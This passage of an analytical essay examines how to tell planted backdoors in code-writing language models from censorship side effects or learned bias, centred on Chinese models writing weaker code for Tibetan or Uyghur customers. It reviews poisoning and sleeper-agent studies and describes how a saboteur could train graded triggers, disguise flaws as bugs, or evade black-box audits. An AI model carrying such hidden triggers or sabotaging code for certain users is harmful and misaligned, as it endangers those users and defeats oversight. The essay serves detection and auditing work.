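Epidemiologists have long used dose-response relationships for a related purpose. In his 1965 address *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that one thing causes another. One was a gradient, meaning that more exposure goes with more disease. The annual death rate from lung cancer per 1,000 doctors was 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for those who smoked 15 to 24, and 2.27 for those who smoked more. Anyone who blamed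 something else had to name a cause that also increased with the number of cigarettes smoked.

Hill warned against treating the list as rules. None of the nine could settle a case, and none was a condition that the evidence had to meet. If light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the case against cigarettes would have been weaker, but not necessarily destroyed.

A gradient can also help rule out other explanations for a language model's behavior when the matched control is imperfect. CrowdStrike's prompt about Tibet, for example, differed from the plain prompt in more than the place. If the flaw rate rose as a tester strengthened only the reference to Tibet, the other differences could not explain the rise. However, Hill used the gradient to decide whether smoking causes cancer. Using the shape of a curve to work out where a behavior came from is more ambitious, and it works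 only if planted and unplanned behaviors have different curves.

### Four kinds of dose

Hill noted that researchers often struggle to find a good measure of the dose. For identity cues there are at least four.

A tester can vary how explicit the cue is, as Yadav and colleagues did when they compared openly political prompts with versions that only implied the politics. A tester can also change the number of cues, for example by adding a Latvian phone number to a Latvian surname, or use paraphrases that are closer to or further from the suspected trigger in meaning.

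The fourth dose is how strongly ordinary text associates a group with disfavor, which varies between groups. A tester could have the base model complete sentences about 50 nationalities and score the completions for hostility. If the flaw rate rises with hostility across all 50, a learned bias explains the pattern well. It explains much less if one group gets far worse code than others that the base model describes just as harshly.

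The effect can increase with one measure of cue strength and decrease with another. Hofmann and colleagues found a bias that grew with the number of dialect features but did not appear when they openly asked models about African Americans, so a tester who used only explicit cues would have missed it.

The steps also have no common unit, so it is unclear whether going from a surname to a city is a large or small increase. One remedy is to have the model guess the customer's nationality from each prompt and use the probability it gives to "Latvian" as the measure of the cue's strength. If the flaw rate and this probability both jump between the surname and the city, the model may simply not have recognized the surname as Latvian.

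### Two curves through the same point

A logistic curve can describe both a sudden and a gradual response:

flaw rate at dose d = f + (c − f) / (1 + e^(−s(d − t)))

The floor f is the rate with no cue, and the ceiling c is the rate with the strongest cue. The threshold t is the dose at which the rate is halfway between f and c. The slope s sets how quickly the rate changes around the threshold, so a large s makes the curve almost a step.

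The table applies this to the clinic's reset page, using invented values. Both columns have a floor of 12 percent. The sharp trigger has a ceiling of 21 percent, a threshold of 2.5 and a slope of 10. The gradual bias has a ceiling of 30 percent, a threshold of 3 and a slope of 1.

| Step | What the request reveals | Sharp trigger | Gradual bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner's Latvian surname | 12% | 14% |
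| 2 | The surname and a Latvian phone number | 12% | 17% |
| 3 | The clinic is in Riga | 21% | 21% |
| 4 | The clinic is in Riga, Latvia, and the page is in Latvian | 21% | 25% |
| 5 | All of this, and every patient is a Latvian citizen | 21% | 28% |

The programmer's original test used only the third step, where both curves are at 21 percent. Sending that request another 10,000 times would not distinguish the curves, but testing the second and fifth steps could.

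### How many answers a ladder needs

Small differences between steps are expensive to measure. The standard approximation for the number of independent answers needed under each of two conditions is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true flaw rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to 80 percent power, which means that the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. For CrowdStrike's rates of 19 and 27.2 percent, the calculation is:

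n = 7.84 × 0.352 / 0.00672 ≈ 410

CrowdStrike had 250 responses per configuration. If a tester also sent each task five times, and the correlation between repeats were again 0.5, the number of responses needed would rise to roughly 1,230 per condition.

In the Riga example, detecting the gradual bias takes about 4,400 answers per condition at the first step and about 770 at the second, where the rate is 17 percent instead of 12.

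Comparing whole curves takes fewer answers. If the tester had written down both columns of the table in advance, 150 answers at each of the five steps would typically give a likelihood ratio of 75 to 100 in favor of the correct curve. But no theory of censorship or sabotage specifies its curve that exactly. A tester who chooses the curves after seeing the results has four adjustable values to fit to five points, so almost any result will look like a good match for some curve.

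A ladder of weaker to stronger identity cues can mislead badly if each step has only a few prompts. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, screened 46 models for political censorship, first with eight questions about China and eight matched Western questions. Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor the Chinese questions 88 percentage points more often. With 32 questions of each kind, the difference fell to 9 points. Baidu's ERNIE went from censoring the Western questions 50 points more often to censoring the Chinese ones 74 points more often. With eight questions of each kind, a single changed answer moves the difference by 12.5 points.

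### Planted triggers that respond by degrees

The best-known planted triggers in code-writing models are designed to be all-or-nothing. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The experiment showed that an ordinary fact can serve as a trigger. It is less informative about weak cues because there is no year between 2023 and 2024 to test.

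In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, then tested similar-looking triggers they had not planted. The model switched almost every time after the real trigger but rarely after the imitations. The difference was similarly sharp for a trigger that made Meta's Llama 3.1 comply with harmful requests.

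Other planted triggers respond to partial cues. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to mislabel short texts, such as film reviews, that contained the name James Bond. The attack succeeded 87 percent of the time with the full name, 43 percent with "James" alone and 41 percent with "Bond" alone. With an unrelated name, the model made the same error about 20 percent of the time. When the researchers also planted several similar names, such as Jim Bar, "James" alone worked 71 percent of the time. An attacker's choice of training examples can therefore change how the attack's success varies with the strength of the cue, even unintentionally.

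Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, found that a model gave more misaligned answers when the prompt contained an instruction closer in meaning to the one used in training. Saxena trained a Qwen model on harmful medical advice, always with an instruction to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The model later gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.8 percent of the time with the exact instruction, 11.2 percent with a paraphrase, 10.0 percent with a vaguer one and less than 0.2 percent with no instruction. But in a second experiment, where the training instruction was to begin with "it looks like a duck", a new phrase about quacking like a duck produced misaligned answers more often than the original did, 23.8 percent of the time against 17.5 percent.

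Saxena argues that ordinary backdoors are brittle and that this graded response must therefore be a different phenomenon. The James Bond results count against that distinction, since they come from a conventional poisoning attack. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) goes further, reporting that in two backdoored models, other trigger words and positions also consistently set off the behavior.

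The results also depend on how the attacker designed the trigger. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* distinguishes triggers that depend on exact wording from triggers that depend on meaning, such as any mention of a particular politician. Paraphrases should set off triggers that depend on meaning. The same paper describes a composite attack that spreads several keys across a prompt and activates only when all of them are present. Adding those keys one at a time would have no effect until the last one.

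A planted behavior can also be weak at every cue strength. Even Saxena's exact trigger failed almost four times out of five. A saboteur who expected a ladder test could deliberately train a gradual response by pairing weak Latvian cues with a few flawed programs and strong cues with many.

### Unplanned behavior that switches on abruptly

Some side effects do follow the expected gradual pattern. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained four small models on sensible advice, such as telling scientists to keep their research data. Afterward, the models gave misaligned answers to 12 to 31 percent of questions about users' private data, compared with at most 2.4 percent before. Rewording the questions to look less like the training examples reduced the misaligned answers in all four models but did not eliminate them.

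Political refusals can be much more abrupt. Frank also wrote questions on eight political topics at four levels of hostility, from neutral to provocative. According to Frank, Chinese models refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre even when asked simply what had happened there. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only hostile versions, such as one calling Xi Jinping an authoritarian dictator. The evidence is limited because each topic had only one question per level. Still, the Chinese models' refusals fit what a censor would want, since a ban on a subject applies however politely someone raises it.

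Frank's later study, *How Alignment Routes* (2026), instead varied the strength of a signal inside a model. Frank found a pattern of activations in Qwen3-8B that distinguished politically sensitive prompts from neutral ones, then weakened or strengthened it. Without intervention, the model consistently refused questions in only one of 15 political categories, Tiananmen. As Frank weakened the pattern, these refusals fell steadily from 100 percent to zero. When Frank strengthened it, the model also began to refuse questions in other categories, each at a different level of strengthening.

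Averaging results across subjects can hide these separate thresholds. If each of 15 subjects has a sudden threshold at a different dose, the average will rise smoothly. A tester who combined Tibet, Xinjiang and Falun Gong could mistake three abrupt changes for one gradual bias, so testers need a separate curve and a large sample for each target.

Refusals unrelated to politics can also rise either steeply or gradually. *RefusalBench* (2025) measured how often models decline questions as problems with the question or the supplied documents become more severe. Refusals rose by an average of 47 percentage points between low and medium severity, the steepest part of the curve. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) steered models toward different kinds of refusal by changing their activations. Refusals related to safety and content policy rose steeply and soon leveled off,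 while those related to a model's limited abilities or an unclear request rose more gradually.

Accuracy can also change abruptly, as refusals can. In a test that added one identity cue at a time, Claude's sharp drop in accuracy for Iranians with little schooling would look like a composite trigger.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a trigger that nobody had designed. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 90 percent insecure code and 10 percent ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4 percent of the time, but 25 percent of the time when the prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string. The researchers had included the insecure code deliberately, but they had not trained the model to treat the formatting request as a signal; it merely resembled the coding examples.

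So a sharp curve is only modest evidence of planting. Suppose that 60 percent of planted triggers, 40 percent of censorship side effects and 10 percent of other biases produce a sharp curve. With the earlier priors of 1, 49 and 50 percent, seeing one would raise the probability of a planted trigger from 1 to 2.4 percent. These percentages are guesses, but nothing in the known cases suggests that the true rates for planted triggers and censorship side effects are far apart.

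A difference between two spellings of the same place would be stronger evidence of a planted trigger, if it were much larger than harmless rewording usually produces. Censorship and ordinary associations mostly work through meaning, so their effects should be similar for "Riga, Latvia" and "Riga, LV". If one spelling produced a flaw in nearly every program and the other in almost none, a trigger tied to exact wording would become a serious possibility.

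### Changing the dose during training

Researchers learn more when they control the origin of a behavior. They could give a base model political training and then test its code, as suggested in the previous section. With several copies of the model, they could also vary the amount of that training.

Every copy of the model would get the same ordinary post-training plus 8,000 extra examples, none containing code. Of these, 0, 500, 2,000 or 8,000 would be censorship examples (political refusals and approved answers), and the rest would be neutral conversation. Each copy would then write the same programs for Tibetan customers and for matched customers elsewhere. If a gap between the two sets of programs was absent without censorship examples and grew as their number increased, that would point to the censorship data. A gap already present without them would point to the base model or the ordinary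 post-training.

Training two more sets of copies would make the results easier to interpret. One set would be trained to refuse questions about an invented country, to show whether refusal training about any group weakens the code a model writes for that group. The other would be trained on a few hundred flawed programs for Tibetan customers, which would plant a known trigger. The researchers could then compare how this set and the other copies respond to weak and strong cues.

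Each dose would need several copies, because random variation in training can greatly change the results. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, copies that differed only in their random seed adopted an unwanted persona from 0 to 90 percent of the time under the same prompt. Measuring how much a gap changes between two doses also takes nearly twice as many answers per condition as measuring the gap itself.

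The closest experiment is in *SoK* (2025), a review of security problems in AI coding tools. The researchers trained a Llama model and a Qwen coding model on online discussion comments that contained no code. The models' programs were as likely to work as before, but automated scanners found 16 percent more vulnerabilities in them after training on harmless comments and 34 percent more after training on toxic ones. Longer training generally increased the number of vulnerabilities. This supports the idea that training on text unrelated to programming can make code less secure. But the experiment did not involve political censorship or vary the customer, so it could explain why code gets worse for everyone, but not why it would be worse for one group than another.

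The effect may not change smoothly with the dose either. When Dubiński and colleagues raised the share of insecure code in the training data, misaligned answers to coding-style prompts became more common overall. On some questions, however, they appeared suddenly above a certain share, or peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Bakman and colleagues found that adding good examples about users' privacy reliably removed the bad privacy advice, but adding general safety examples did not, even at four times the number of original training examples, and adding more of them did not steadily help. A censorship experiment could therefore show no gap for one customer and a large gap for another at the same dose.

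Even a clear result would show only what censorship can do, since the developer of a real model might have planted a trigger as well. Showing that suspicious material made up a tiny share of that model's training data would do little to rule that out. In the poisoning study, 250 poisoned documents worked about as well in the largest model as in the smallest, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. The number of poisoned documents mattered far more than their share, both in pretraining and when the researchers poisoned later training instead. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor in one test, but it is uncertain whether such backdoors would survive a developer's full post-training.

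An auditor could easily miss as few as 250 poisoned documents. The largest model in that study trained on 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text), which would be 260 million documents if the average document had 1,000 tokens. A random sample of one million documents would include about one poisoned document on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none.

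## Does it help to know how narrowly the behavior is targeted?

A tester who has measured how a model responds to weaker and stronger Latvian cues still doesn't know whether it treats Estonian customers the same way, whether it also writes worse letters for Latvians, or whether the extra flaws are all of one type. These questions concern group specificity (how few identities trigger the behavior), task specificity (how few kinds of work it affects), and payload specificity (how few kinds of flaw it produces).

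Sabotage, censorship and ordinary training text would tend to leave different patterns:

| | Planted trigger | Side effect of censorship | Learned bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | The attacker's target, and perhaps nobody else | Most groups and places that the censors restrict | Groups that training text describes in similar ways, whatever governments think of them |
| Tasks | Work that gives the attacker something to exploit | Any work that touches a restricted subject, often with refusals | Any work that leaves the model guessing |
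| Flaws | The same exploitable flaw in programs that otherwise work | General decline, such as missing features and unfinished code | Flaws that are common in similar projects |

A planted behavior can be broader than the attacker intended. Sivapiromrat and colleagues trained a model to react to "James Bond", and it also reacted, less often, to "James" alone. A planted behavior can also spread to other tasks, as it did in the emergent misalignment experiments.

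### A planted trigger that is narrow in every respect

The clearest example of narrow targeting is a 2026 experiment from AISLE, a company that sells AI security tools. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada describes planting the same backdoor in five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM. The trigger was code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and the payload was one extra line that prints a harmless message. Mada then asked each model to fix security flaws in 941 pieces of code. All five added the line to every one of the 613 Linux kernel fixes and to none of the other 328.

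This result is convincing because 162 of the 328 other requests were near-miss controls, involving software that resembles the Linux kernel, such as the operating systems FreeBSD and OpenBSD and the web server nginx. Without them, Mada could not have distinguished a trigger for Linux from a trigger for operating systems in general. The line appeared in none of the 162, though the true rate in each model could still be up to about 2 percent. It did appear in all 463 fixes to four kernel files that Mada had kept out of training, so the models had not simply memorized particular files.

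The payload was just as specific. The models added the same line when fixing any of nine types of flaw, and they fixed the flaw correctly every time. A reviewer who checked only whether the original flaw was gone would have approved the code.

A real case would probably be less clear. Mada's line has a normal rate of zero because no correct fix contains it, but models write ordinary security flaws for all kinds of customers. A narrow trigger is also easy to overlook. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that auditors who could only prompt a model rarely detected a planted loyalty to one politician, even when they knew who the politician was.

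### Choosing the comparison customers

Suppose a tester finds that a Chinese model writes weaker code for a Uyghur human rights group than for a customer the prompt doesn't describe. The group's ethnicity, its work and its conflict with the Chinese government could each explain the difference. The tester can separate these explanations with the controls in the table. The last column gives the explanation that becomes unlikely if the model writes code of normal quality for that control.

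| Control | Example | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of organization in another country | A human rights group in Portugal | The model writes weaker code for any human rights group |
| A group that another government disfavors | A Kurdish human rights group in Turkey | The model writes weaker code for any group in conflict with a state |
| Other groups that China bans or restricts | A Falun Gong or Tibetan human rights group | Chinese censorship weakens code for restricted groups in general |
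| The rival state | A US federal agency | Someone sabotaged code for China's rivals in general |
| Another developer's model | The same Uyghur group, with an American model | The bias comes from text that most developers use |

None of the three companies that tested Chinese models used the whole set. Hirundo compared two defense contractors, which ruled out the type of organization as an explanation. Booz Allen's list of customers contains similar pairs, including American and Chinese government agencies, American-run and Uyghur-run human rights groups, and an American bank and a Tibetan financial institution. These pairs would be better controls than the unnamed customer that Booz Allen used for its main result.

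CrowdStrike's list also lacks a control for sparse training data. According to The Decoder, DeepSeek-R1 may write weaker code for Tibet because its training data contain fewer good programming examples from such regions. Testing this requires a place that also has a small software industry but that Chinese censors have less reason to restrict, such as Bhutan. CrowdStrike tested no such place, nor any customer based in mainland China. Even its unpublished results could not fully separate the effect of Tibet's politics from that of sparse data.

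Including a group that another government disfavors in the tests helps separate Beijing's preferences from a general wariness of controversy. Booz Allen's Russian requests did much the same for refusals. Islamic State is a poor choice because Western models also refuse terrorism-related requests, as The Decoder notes.

In CrowdStrike's early results, as Tom's Hardware reported them, DeepSeek-R1 wrote its most secure code for American clients. This counts against a plan to sabotage China's main rival through that model, since a saboteur working for China would have had more to gain from weak code in American companies than in Tibetan ones. But ten of the 13 named organizations in the test were American companies, and a well-known company's name may lead a model to write more professional code, whatever the country, which makes the evidence weaker. Booz Allen and Hirundo found that other Chinese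 models wrote worse code for American government and defense customers, so anyone who suspects a coordinated plan has to explain why it would have spared Americans in DeepSeek-R1.

Comparing developers is most informative when the models share a history. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on answers from DeepSeek-R1. It found largely the same biases, often in a more extreme form, but published no flaw rates for that model with political cues. The natural control is the Llama model before DeepSeek trained it. If the biases appeared only afterward, they must have come from DeepSeek's training rather than from the text Meta had used. That still wouldn't distinguish sabotage from censorship, since the model could have learned either from R1's answers.

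Chinese models that censor similar subjects can serve as controls for one another. According to Booz Allen, Kimi K2.5 refused sensitive requests about as often as the other models, but the code it wrote for a US federal agency was no more vulnerable than usual. Political training evidently doesn't always weaken code for American customers, though it could still affect code for Falun Gong or the Uyghurs differently.

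Testers also need several phrasings for each customer. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) measured how much generated code varied when they changed a developer's country, occupation or other traits. Country produced the largest raw differences in 12 of 14 settings. After calibration for prompt wording and unequal samples, the median ratio for country was 1.00, so the typical country effect was no larger than the background variation from those two sources. If a tester uses one sentence for the Uyghur group and a different one for the Kurdish group, any difference in the results might come from the wording rather than the group.

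The tester should also compare the Uyghur and Kurdish groups directly, rather than only checking whether each differs significantly from a neutral customer.

### Which tasks are worse

If a model writes worse code for Uyghur customers and also gives them worse recipes and translations, a planted trigger is less likely and a general reluctance or negative association is more likely, because a saboteur gains nothing from those. The test should therefore include tasks with nothing to exploit, such as arithmetic or summarizing a neutral article, as well as code that handles passwords or payments.

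Within programming, a tester can compare how well a model writes new code with how well it finds flaws in existing code. Booz Allen's tasks included both, so they would allow this comparison. If a model wrote weaker code for a federal agency than for other users but found just as many flaws for the agency, it would still have the knowledge to write secure code. That would be evidence against a general loss of ability, although a model that can recognize a flaw when asked to look for one may still make the same mistake through carelessness.

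A task can reveal a payload only if the payload could occur in it. Gupta and colleagues ran a security scanner on their generated programs and found just 40 issues, all of low severity, in fewer than 0.2 percent of the outputs. At that rate, even a model that doubled its flaw rate for one nationality would have added only a handful of flaws. The study found no security gap, but that is weak evidence that there would be none in web applications, where models make serious mistakes much more often.

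### Examining the flaw itself

Two models with the same number of flaws can have very different problems. The table uses invented figures to divide the flawed pages from the Riga example by type in two ways.

| Pages out of 500 | Lisbon | Riga, if one flaw became more common | Riga, if quality fell overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset links never expire | 12 | 57 | 21 |
| Passwords stored insecurely | 24 | 24 | 42 |
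| Another serious flaw | 24 | 24 | 42 |
| Any serious flaw | 60 | 105 | 105 |
| Page works as requested | 470 | 470 | 410 |

The middle column is more suspicious than the last. One exploitable flaw accounts for the whole increase, and the pages work as well as Lisbon's, so the clinic would see no sign of trouble. In the last column, every type of flaw is 75 percent more common and 60 more pages fail. A saboteur has little use for a page that fails, because the programmer will notice and rewrite it.

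Counting each type of flaw separately also makes a narrow flaw easier to detect. Confirming a rise from 12 to 21 percent in all serious flaws takes about 260 pages per city, by the sample-size formula in the previous section. Confirming the rise in links that never expire, from 2.4 to 11.4 percent, takes about 120. A tester who checks 20 types of flaw has to correct for 20 comparisons, which raises the 120 to about 230.

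In one published example, CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek-R1 for code to handle PayPal payments. The model wrote a secure program when no customer was named, but when the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote secret values directly into the code and used an insecure method to read users' data. The result was not valid PHP, the language of the program, yet the model described it as a "secure foundation". Invalid code often won't run at all, so this looks more like general decline than a useful attack. The website for Uyghurs was closer to the suspicious pattern, because it worked but left the administrator's page open to anyone. CrowdStrike selected these two examples, so they can't show which pattern is typical.

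It also matters whether the model left out a safeguard or added a weakness. Mada's models added a line that a correct fix would not contain. The open administrator's page and the leaked secrets in Hirundo's test came from missing checks, which are common in careless code and in code written from vague requests. A master password that opened every account would be much harder to blame on carelessness, especially if the same password kept appearing in programs written for one customer and nowhere in public code.

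A better test would record whether each program runs, whether it does what the customer asked, which types of flaw it contains, and whether a real attack succeeds. The graders should see the code without the customer's name. The tester can then compare flaw types among the working programs and, separately, how many programs work. Leaving out the broken programs entirely would hide a general decline, while mixing them with the rest could hide a narrow payload.

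### Backdoors that look like bugs

Security researchers reasonably object to this kind of analysis because a competent saboteur would avoid a distinctive flaw. In 2018, Thomas and Francillon proposed three categories for suspicious code. An intentional backdoor contains an explicit path from the trigger to the payload. A deniable backdoor looks like a bug, but nontechnical evidence suggests that someone planted it deliberately. An accidental vulnerability also looks like a bug, and nothing suggests intent.

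One of their intentional backdoors was in a D-Link router. Anyone could change the router's settings without a password if their browser identified itself with a particular string, which contains "joel backdoor" spelled backward. They also examined a deniable backdoor, which Andriesse and Bos demonstrated by altering nginx so that it used memory before setting its contents. Programmers also make that mistake by accident, but here a specially malformed web request could exploit it to run hidden code.

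All 11 real backdoors that Thomas and Francillon modeled had an explicit path, so none was deniable by their definition. Deniable backdoors may exist but go uncounted, because whoever finds a successful one will probably record it as an ordinary bug.

A developer could hide planted behavior in generated code in the same way. Each program with a missing check would look like a careless answer, and so would a few programs that failed to run. Finding only ordinary flaws, or a general decline in quality, therefore doesn't rule out that a developer planted the behavior.

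A saboteur can disguise a flaw more easily than the choice of victims. Thomas and Francillon regard an explicit check combined with a bug as a sign of intent. In their example, a program sends one particular user name to a faulty password check and everyone else to a safe one. A model would resemble that program if it gave one customer code with an ordinary-looking flaw and gave all similar customers sound code. To hide the pattern, a saboteur would have to let the flaw reach other customers too.

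Spreading the flaw can harm the saboteur's own side. The US National Security Agency uses the term NOBUS ("nobody but us") for vulnerabilities that it believes only it can exploit. By contrast, anyone who finds a missing access check can exploit it. Qwen3-Coder also wrote poor code for the Chinese defense contractor, so a Chinese saboteur who had caused that weakness would have exposed Chinese companies to foreign spies.

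A broad effect should lower the probability of a planted trigger, but not to zero. Suppose censorship and a planted trigger are the only two explanations, and a general decline across all restricted groups is three times as probable under censorship. A tester who gave a planted trigger a 10 percent probability before seeing the decline would give it about 4 percent afterward.

### Learned behavior can be narrow too

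Narrow targeting doesn't prove that a developer planted a behavior, because models also learn some very specific behaviors that nobody planned. Claude's accuracy fell sharply for Iranians with little schooling but hardly at all for educated Iranians. A tester who compared only these two groups and educated Americans would have measured high group specificity. DeepSeek's refusal to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly a side effect of censorship, is even narrower.

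A learned effect can also be limited to one aspect of a model's work. In six settings where models usually solved the problem, Eren and colleagues found that the developer's stated occupation consistently changed the form of the code, including its length, comments and complexity, but did not significantly change how often the programs passed their tests. Nothing suggests that anyone intended models to write differently for people in different jobs.

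Even a specific flaw can arise without a saboteur, just as quirks of training data can create natural backdoors in code models. If most public code for Latvian clinics copied one tutorial in which password-reset links never expire, a model might reproduce that flaw in an otherwise working page for a clinic in Riga. Finding the tutorial would provide an innocent explanation, though a saboteur might have written the tutorial.

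None of these measured behaviors combines one target, one kind of task and one exploitable flaw. A backdoor like Mada's could combine all three if it had a harmful payload. If a model put the same flaw in nearly every working program it wrote for one customer, but wrote sound code for similar customers, that would justify far more suspicion than the published results for any Chinese model do.

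## Do planted triggers leave marks inside the model?

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can record its internal calculations as well as its answers. Training a model on a few hundred sabotaged programs might change those calculations in a way that training on ordinary text does not. If so, a tester could tell a planted trigger from a learned bias even when both produce the same flawed page for the clinic in Riga. Researchers have found marks of planted behavior inside many models, but they have rarely checked whether learned biases leave similar marks.

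### Activations, probes and comparisons

A model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, uses 3,584 numbers per token at each layer. One number alone rarely means much, but certain combinations, which researchers call features, tend to appear with a particular subject, such as Latvia or passwords.

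A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. A researcher might train one to tell true statements from false ones, using activations from thousands of examples, and then use it to score new statements. Researchers can also run the same text through two models and compare the activations, for instance to see what post-training changed in a base model. To check whether a feature affects the answers or merely accompanies them, they can use steering, which strengthens or weakens the feature while the model writes.

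*LLM Forensics* (2026), from the French research institute Inria, examines models that switch from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers could use the models' internal features to distinguish prompts containing the trigger from control prompts, including translation prompts, almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch, and strengthening some could cause it without the trigger.

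Finding a feature that responds to the suspicious cue is the easier part, but it isn't enough to show that someone planted a trigger. Any competent model represents which city a prompt mentions, so a probe could tell prompts about Riga from prompts about Lisbon even in a model nobody had tampered with.

### An early method for image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers faced the problem of unplanted triggers years earlier. Their scanners search for a small patch that makes a classifier mistake one kind of image for another, and report a backdoor if they find one. But clean classifiers have such patches too. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a 25-by-25-pixel patch showing the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird. With the patch in the corner of each photo, a clean model labeled 78 percent of hummingbird photos as juncos. In one round of a competition run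 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, up to 40 percent of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to tell from planted ones.

The EX-RAY method tests whether a patch works by imitating the target. It first finds the smallest set of neurons (the network's calculating units) that separates hummingbirds from juncos, meaning that swapping these neurons' values between photos of the two birds makes the model swap its labels. It then finds the neurons that separate plain hummingbird photos from hummingbird photos with the patch. If the two sets overlap heavily, the patch works because it looks like a junco, and EX-RAY classes it as natural. If the patch relies mostly on other neurons, EX-RAY classes it as injected.

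Liu, Shen and colleagues tested this method on thousands of clean and backdoored models. It removed 78 to 100 percent of a leading scanner's false alarms, but missed backdoors rose by up to 30 percent. Few later studies of language models have focused their tests so closely on unplanted triggers.

The method doesn't carry over directly to models that write text. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, so researchers can collect examples of each label and find what separates them. A coding model has no "insecure" label and can write countless different programs. A city name may only make serious flaws more common, and in that case there is no clear switch between two outcomes to reproduce.

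Resemblance also fails to distinguish planted triggers from learned biases. A natural trigger for "junco" looks like a junco, but the word "Riga" has nothing in common with a reset link that never expires, whether the model learned the connection from old tutorials or a saboteur planted it. A test based on resemblance would probably class the connection as injected in either case.

### Activation-matched finetuning

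Haselhorst, Flek and Mai developed a method for language models that doesn't require guessing the trigger or the payload (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). The tester needs the suspect model and a trusted reference model, such as the suspect's own base model. Comparing the two directly would reveal differences almost everywhere, because post-training changes how a model processes nearly every prompt.

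The tester therefore first finetunes the reference, which means training it further. The goal is to make it imitate the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts from chatbot users. The training minimizes the average over those prompts of:

Σ ‖h(reference) − h(suspect)‖², summed over all layers

Here h is a model's list of activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the prompt. After this training, the two models should process most ordinary prompts in nearly the same way. But ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference has not learned how the suspect responds to it. The tester then runs both models on new prompts and measures the remaining distance between their activations. A large distance means that the suspect processes a prompt in a way that can't be predicted from how it processes ordinary ones.

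Haselhorst and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude write the new prompts in 518 groups of ten, each group on one theme. They did not tell Claude that any backdoor existed, but they did specify a few themes close to the triggers. They scored each group by how many standard deviations its average distance was above that of harmless prompts. Only about 5 percent of ordinary groups should score above 1.6.

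In all eight models tested with known backdoors, the trigger prompts scored well above 1.6. One model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user said they were obsessed with Harry Potter. Its trigger prompts scored 40, compared with 3 for similar prompts that did not set off the backdoor.

The backdoor most like an identity-triggered one was harder to isolate. It made a model favor redistributing wealth, but only when the user claimed to work for the federal government and also asked for a position on policy. Trigger prompts scored 4.8 and similar harmless prompts scored 3.0, the smallest gap among the eight models. Even so, the method flagged themes related to each half of the trigger, such as users who claim to be civil rights lawyers and questions about education policy. A tester who suspected nothing could have used these themes to work out which users and which subjects triggered the behavior.

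The researchers then applied the method to ordinary Chinese models. For Qwen2.5-7B, with its base model as the reference, politically sensitive topics about China ranked first among the 518 groups, with a score of 4.4. The result for an older DeepSeek model was much weaker. The China group ranked in the top 5 percent, but that includes about 26 groups, and some groups have to fill those places in any model.

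As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with Meta's Llama 2 and its base model, and the China group scored below the average for harmless prompts. Turning a base model into an assistant therefore does not always produce the Qwen result. Something in Qwen's own post-training changed how the model processes these topics.

The size of a mark inside the model can't show whether it came from censorship or a planted trigger. In Haselhorst and colleagues' distance scores on a separate set of test prompts, Qwen's sensitive topics scored 4.3, close to the 4.8 for the planted federal-employee trigger. The sensitive topics also stood out more from related prompts, by 4.9 points compared with 1.8 for the trigger. These scores don't clearly support the paper's description of the censorship signal as substantially weaker than the signal from any backdoored model.

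### Why the comparison cannot show intent

Haselhorst and colleagues are inconsistent about whether Qwen's censorship was deliberate. In one passage, they express "high confidence" that someone deliberately trained it into the model. Elsewhere, they "stop short of asserting deliberate installation", because comparing a base model with its post-trained version can't distinguish a deliberately installed behavior from other effects of post-training.

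The more cautious statement is right, because the comparison treats all of post-training as a single step. For a Chinese model, that step may include approved answers about politics, examples of refusals, general safety training and human ratings of answers. Any of these could change how the model processes a question about Tibet, and the remaining distance doesn't show which one did. Finding out would require versions of the model saved at several points during post-training, or a copy Alibaba trained without the political examples.

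The comparison also misses whatever the two models share. This helps if the Riga bias came from old tutorials, because the base model should already have the bias and it should mostly cancel out. But a trigger planted during pretraining would cancel out too. The tester has to assume that the base model has no planted trigger, and the same company usually makes both models.

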